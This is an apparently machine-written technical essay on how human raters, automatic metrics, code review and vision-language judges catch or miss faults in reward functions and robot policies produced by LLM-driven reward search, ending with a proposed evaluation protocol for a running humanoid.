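Their theorem is about a program that learns from unlimited comparisons. But the argument above applies to anyone who picks the policy with the highest apparent value, including a rater who picks the best of six. Real raters add noise because they see only one video of each policy, not its average behavior.

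More data doesn't necessarily help. If two rollouts look identical on video but one uses ten times as much force, we can't tell from people's choices how much they would mind the force. Lang and colleagues show that some of this ambiguity can remain even when the program has an exact model of what raters see and what they believe about the rest. In four small experiments, a program that didn't account for the raters' limited view never learned the best policy. One that did account for it learned the best policy in three of the four, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

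### What raters catch and metrics miss

People do notice faults that nobody thought to measure. The volunteer in ICPL rejected the leg-lift jump, and anyone watching the kettle task would notice a kettle that never tips.

Raters can also recognise progress that a score doesn't reward. In the racing game Enduro, a learning program rarely overtakes other cars by random exploration, so it has little to learn from. Christiano and colleagues' raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their choices outperformed the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score. On their Ant task, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot standing upright.

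Images can reveal errors in a robot's own success check. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot that inserts a peg into a socket. The robot's check used only data from its joints, and 32% of the insertions it counted as successes had failed. In a test, a program trained to find these false successes from an image of the final state caught 45 of 48 (94%), while one that used joint velocities caught 31 (65%). This shows that the image contained the necessary information, but a person might not have noticed it.

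The table compares raters with hand-written metrics. A metric's strengths depend on what its author included, and on running it over enough episodes.

| Fault | Rater watching a few videos | Hand-written metric | Evidence about raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless or reversed term in the reward code | Misses it if the motion looks fine | Misses it if the score stays high | Cases in ICPL, REvolve and ROSETTA |
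| Slightly lower speed | Often misses it | Measures it directly | One ICPL session, with some doubt about the scores |
| Ignored commands | Probably misses them | Catches them by comparing motion and command | ICPL's researchers expected this and didn't test it |
| Hand that only seems to hold an object | Misses it from a bad angle | Catches it if it uses the object's position | A case from preference learning, not reward evolution |
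| Failure in 1% of episodes | Usually misses it | Catches it over hundreds of episodes | Arithmetic |
| Strange movement that earns a high score | Usually catches it | Misses it unless the author foresaw it | ICPL's jump and Eureka's humanoid |

A vision-language model that judges videos misses many of the things a human rater misses, because it receives the same images, and it may receive fewer of them. *RoboJev*'s model receives widely spaced frames, so it can miss a brief contact, a spill or a recovery that a person watching the whole video might notice. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how reliably such models judge robots, includes samples with only the first and last frames. A judge might be able to tell from those two frames that a cup ended up on the shelf, but not that the robot dropped it on the way.

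## Which checks can catch what raters miss?

The simulator already records most of what raters can't see on video, including joint forces, commanded velocities and every fall in every episode. A program can test these records against limits, or the rater can see them next to the video. Other checks apply to the reward code.

### Automatic limits

For tasks that are hard to judge from video, Yu and colleagues suggest combining preferences with "partially defined metrics", but they leave this to future work. A partial metric covers only the requirements that are easy to measure. For example, a program could reject any car that collides too often, and people would then compare the driving style of the rest. REvolve would need little new code for this, because its simulators already end an episode when the car crashes or the humanoid falls.

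A program can also check far more episodes than a person can. If a policy has to complete 300 episodes without falling, one that falls in 1% of episodes will pass only 5% of the time. But a policy that falls in just 0.1% of episodes would also fail this test 26% of the time.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues came close to this design in Gran Turismo. A driver dropped to last place if it spent too long touching other cars or off the track. To set the limits, they trained five drivers on the experts' reward and took the longest collision and off-track times among them. But they applied the limits only to finished drivers, not during the search. They also kept only the middle half of 100 races, ranked by performance. This represents a typical race fairly but may leave out the worst accidents, so a safety limit should count every race.

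Limits can also reject the wrong policy. In ICPL's jumping task, a rule that the humanoid must leave the ground would have removed the clip that the volunteer chose in the first round and kept the leg-lift jump. Early in a search, limits may reject every candidate. If 80% of first-round candidates fall too often, all six will fail the test in about a quarter of searches. It is safer to show raters the test results next to the clips at first and start rejecting candidates in later rounds.

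Using a metric to pick the winner is riskier than using it only to reject candidates. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) found in *CoRe* that a robot arm rewarded only for hammering in a nail learned to strike with the handle. They warn that choosing reward code by task completion can favour the same behaviour. A success check could still reject arms that miss the nail, as long as a person then chooses among those that hit it.

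### Better displays

The best evidence that extra data helps a judge comes from a vision-language model. In Gran Turismo, it agreed with human experts on 63% of pairs when it saw only video and on 74% when it also received telemetry, the recorded data on each car's movement. People might benefit less, since they understand video better. Telemetry could also distract them, because a rater who sees each humanoid's speed may simply pick the fastest, which a program could do without a rater. It would make more sense to display what the video doesn't show, such as force or, in the Anymal task, an arrow for the commanded direction.

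Camera angle is easy to change in a simulator. When Ni and colleagues rendered images for a learned reward, they made the robot arm transparent and pointed the camera at the objects, so the hand couldn't hide an object behind it. They didn't compare this view with an ordinary one, and a transparent arm would be a poor choice for judging how the arm moves. Two ordinary views side by side would work for judging both the objects and the arm's movement.

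Clips should also start from the same position. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which ranks robot policies from video, compares policies only on the same task with the same starting layout. It uses identical cameras and rendering, and hides which policy produced each clip. ICPL's humanoids could still run in different directions in front of a fixed camera, so a camera that follows the robot would help there.

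Showing raters each policy's worst episode is probably the easiest improvement. If a humanoid falls in 5% of episodes, a rater who watches three random clips has a 14% chance of seeing a fall. If a program runs 100 episodes and shows the rater the shortest one, the chance is over 99%. Each policy needs the same number of episodes, or the policy with more would look worse. The rater should also see a typical clip, because otherwise a rare stumble could outweigh a generally better gait.

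The program shouldn't use the evolved reward to find the worst episode. The speed term in REvolve's printed driving reward has the wrong sign, so sorting by that reward could put some of the best driving at the bottom. The program could sort by episode length or peak force instead, because neither depends on the reward code.

### New raters for the final comparison

The policy that wins a search usually got part of its high rating by luck. If 16 policies drive equally well but their Elo ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 50 points, the highest rating will be about 88 points too high on average. New comparisons by new people remove this advantage because every policy starts again at 1500. Hazra and colleagues did this for the final ratings in REvolve, using raters who had not taken part in the search.

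The new raters also haven't spent several generations getting used to a particular gait. But they used the same interface as the raters in the search, so they couldn't see anything the clips didn't show. New raters would add more if they also saw something new, such as another camera angle or the worst of 100 episodes. Even then, they could only choose among the finalists, not recover a better policy that the search discarded.

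### Reading a humanoid's reward

The best humanoid reward that Hazra and colleagues found with REvolve has three terms:

R = (exp(0.1v) − 1) − 0.05 × Var(q) − h

Here v is the forward speed and q is four numbers that describe the torso's rotation. The penalty h is 0 when the torso's height z is between 1 and 2, and exp(−|z − 1.5|) otherwise.

According to a comment in the code, the middle term encourages stability. It can't measure stability, because it takes the variance of four numbers at a single moment, not over time. When the humanoid stands upright facing forward, the four numbers are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the term subtracts 0.009 points. It subtracts nothing when all four are equal, a pose in which the torso is horizontal. The term therefore slightly favours lying down, but it can never subtract more than 0.0125 points per step, while the speed term adds about 0.76 at the policy's average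 speed of 5.67.

The height penalty is also backwards, shrinking from 0.61 when the torso has just dropped below 1 to 0.37 when it has sunk to 0.5. This hardly matters because the episode ends when the torso leaves the permitted range, so a humanoid that falls loses about 0.76 points for every step it could still have run. That loss is a much stronger reason to stay up than the penalty. A reader has to know how episodes end to see that the mistake is harmless.

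The reader would also notice that no term measures whether the movement is "more human like", although GPT-4's instructions said it should be. No term limits effort or contact forces either, although the simulator supplies both. A video wouldn't reveal that nothing in the reward discourages damaging forces.

But the reward code doesn't determine how the humanoid will look. Many gaits reach the same speed, and which one appears depends on the learning algorithm and on chance. A reader who rejected this reward because it lacked a human-likeness term would have discarded the policy that new raters rated highest of the five humanoids they compared.

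REvolve's best driving reward has another problem that is easier to find in the code than on video. It sets a penalty of 100 for a crash and 10 for driving below 4.5 metres per second, but the last line limits the total to between −1 and 1, so both penalties become 1. A crash ends the episode, so a car that crawls for 50 steps loses 50 points, while one that crashes immediately loses only 1. The final car had evidently learned to drive fast enough to avoid both penalties, but another training run might get stuck before learning this.

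Programs can do some of this reading. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues already run each new reward function on random states to make sure it doesn't crash. The same step could include pairs of states where one should score higher than the other, such as an upright torso and a horizontal one, or a gentle step and a violent one. If a term meant to reward stability scores the horizontal torso higher, the language model can fix it before anyone trains a policy.

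Predicting overall behaviour from code is much harder than finding a reversed term. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. Given the code and an expert's ranking of example runs, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time. More than half of the practitioners did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

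### Does the reward agree with the raters?

The same study tested a score that compares the order in which a reward ranks recorded runs with the order a person prefers. Its name is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. If there are no ties, the score is:

σ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the reward reverses every choice. The full formula, Kendall's tau-b, also adjusts for ties.

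*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives an example in which a car earns a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward therefore ranks the risky driver above the parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and the risky driver form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on five of them, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

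Calculating the score uses existing recordings and doesn't require training. The practitioners picked the better reward function 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time when they saw it for each function. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. Average mental workload, on a 7-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score and to 1.83 with both the score and the plot.

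These results are a best case, because the "expert" ranking came from the task metric and the researchers used the same metric to decide which reward was better. The follow-up study on Lunar Lander, in which the score helped practitioners tune reward weights, is more realistic because one of the researchers labelled the clips by eye. Muslimani and colleagues showed the total reward of both clips in every pair to the group that didn't get the score. Those participants could have counted the agreements themselves, so the score apparently helped by making the information much easier to use.

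Small sets of preferences may be too unreliable for automatic filtering. In Gran Turismo, the system wrote ten reward functions per round and used the score to decide which five to train. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues later found that the score didn't predict which driver would win until about 100 preferences had been collected, but each search had collected at most 40. They conclude that the filter probably didn't help much. REvolve collects 200 comparisons in its first generation, which might be enough. ICPL's best and worst choices imply nine comparisons per round, so it would have only 45 after five rounds.

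Ni and colleagues use agreement with preferences to select the reward code in every round. On seven tasks measured by success rate, the code-only version of their method averaged 53% before this selection and 83% after four rounds of it. Eureka, which selected code by task completion, averaged 76%. The gain doesn't show the effect of human choices alone, because the preferences came from a model and the language model also rewrote the code between rounds. Each result also averages only three runs.

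A reward can score high and still be bad for training. The binary check for an open cabinet ranks every success above every failure, but the policy trained on it never opened the cabinet. The score also reflects the raters' mistakes. If people prefer humanoids that use damaging force because they look energetic, a reward that encourages that force will score high.

Checking a reward function against raters' preferences can still expose faults that people would object to. Suppose one car drives at the ideal 9.75 metres per second, 0.3 metres from the centre of the road, with slightly uneven steering. Another swerves at 12 metres per second. REvolve's printed driving reward gives the first car about 0.47 points per step and the second the full 1 point. If raters compared the two and preferred the first, the agreement score would drop, a sign that the speed term is reversed.

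### Vision-language models as raters

A model can watch hundreds of clips without getting tired. Three recent papers measured how well such models judge pairs of robot or car videos:

| Study | Model's input | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo | Video and telemetry | Human experts | 74% agreement |
| Gran Turismo | Video only | Human experts | 63% agreement |
| *R2S-Eval*, standard simulated tasks | Video | Majority of three people | 78% to 87%, depending on the model |
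| *R2S-Eval*, simulation matched to a real robot | Video | Majority of three people | 88.5% to 93%, depending on the model |
| *CoRe* | Reduced video | Task completion | 51.5% right, 15% wrong, 33.5% no preference |

The percentages depend heavily on how hard the pairs are. In Gran Turismo, the experts agreed with each other only 79% of the time, so 74% is close to the practical limit. But the experts judged from video alone, and when the model was also given only video, it did much worse than they did. In Wang and colleagues' matched simulation, three of the six policies succeeded in more than half of their attempts and the other three almost never did, so many of those comparisons must have been easy.

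A model can also agree with a rater and be wrong, if both miss the same problem, such as an excessive force. Ni and colleagues instead checked their model against task completion. When it gave a preference, it was right about 77% of the time.

The models share several human weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' models can judge contact and effort only from what is visible. They also ranked one policy above another that had a slightly higher success rate, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the preferred policy's better execution. The ranking may be right, but the same preference for good-looking movement can mislead people.

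Models have weaknesses too. In *R2S-Eval*, the model first describes each video in words and then compares the descriptions, so it can't use anything the descriptions leave out. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the two videos, the model kept its choice in 91.5% of cases, but on close pairs it tended to favour whichever came first. According to *TrustRoboReward* (2026), models' scores for single videos also often conflict with their choices between pairs.

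These inconsistencies can be warnings. A program can ask for each judgement with the pair shown in both orders, and send the pair to a person if the answer changes. A second opinion also helps when the errors are independent. For example, if a person is right 80% of the time and a model 75%, they agree on 65% of pairs, and about 92% of those shared answers are right. When neither can see a fault, their shared answer is no more reliable than a single one.

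Models are therefore most useful for screening episodes that no person would watch. Wang and colleagues recorded 200 clips per task for each policy in the matched simulation, while an ICPL volunteer sees one clip per candidate. A model could screen all 200 clips and pick out the strangest few for a person to review, even if its own ratings were unreliable.

### A protocol for running naturally

The following protocol combines these checks for a humanoid told to "run naturally." No study has tested it as a whole, and the speed limit and example candidates are invented.

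| Requirement | Who checks it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on its feet | Metric | No falls in 300 episodes |
| Actually runs | Metric | Average speed of at least 3 metres per second |
| Doesn't damage itself | Metric | Joint and contact forces below the real robot's limits |
| Looks natural | Rater | Paired clips from two angles, including each policy's worst episode |
| Reward terms do what their names suggest | Code reader | Pairs of test states, such as upright and horizontal |
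| The reward covers every stated requirement | Code reader | Notes any gap for the next prompt but doesn't reject the code |

Speed is only a minimum here, so an odd gait gains nothing by being slightly faster. One round then works like this:

1. The language model writes six reward functions. A program runs them on the test states, a person reads any term that fails, and the model corrects it.
2. Reinforcement learning trains six policies, and the program runs each one for 300 episodes.
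3. In the first two rounds, the rater sees every policy along with its test results. From the third round on, the program removes policies that break a limit, unless fewer than two would remain.
4. The rater picks the most natural runner and writes down why, or reports that the clips don't show enough to decide.
5. A vision-language model judges the same clips in both orders. If it consistently disagrees with the rater, a second person looks at the pair.
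6. The next prompt contains the chosen code, the rater's comment, the test results and any gaps that the code reader found.

Suppose in the fourth round, policy A runs at 5.8 metres per second but exceeds the force limit by 40%. Policy B falls in 12 of its 300 episodes, and policies C and D move too slowly. Policies E and F pass every test at 4.4 and 3.6 metres per second. The rater prefers F because E drags one foot. A search that maximised speed would have selected A, and a rater who saw only a video might have chosen it too.

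Once the search has collected about 100 comparisons, the language model can write 12 reward functions per round, and the program can train only the six that best match the raters' choices. Picking one runner out of six gives only five comparisons, so collecting 100 would take at least 20 rounds. A short search would have to skip this filter or collect extra comparisons.

At the end, the program tests the finalists on 300 new episodes with different starting positions and small pushes. New raters then compare the finalists that pass, viewing them from a camera angle that nobody used during the search.

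Researchers could test the protocol on humanoid policies with deliberate faults. They would train some with a reversed force penalty, some to stumble in 2% of episodes and some to limp, then mix them with sound policies. One group of raters would judge all the policies from ordinary videos, and another would judge them using the full protocol. Comparing the results would show which faults each check catches and how many sound policies it rejects.
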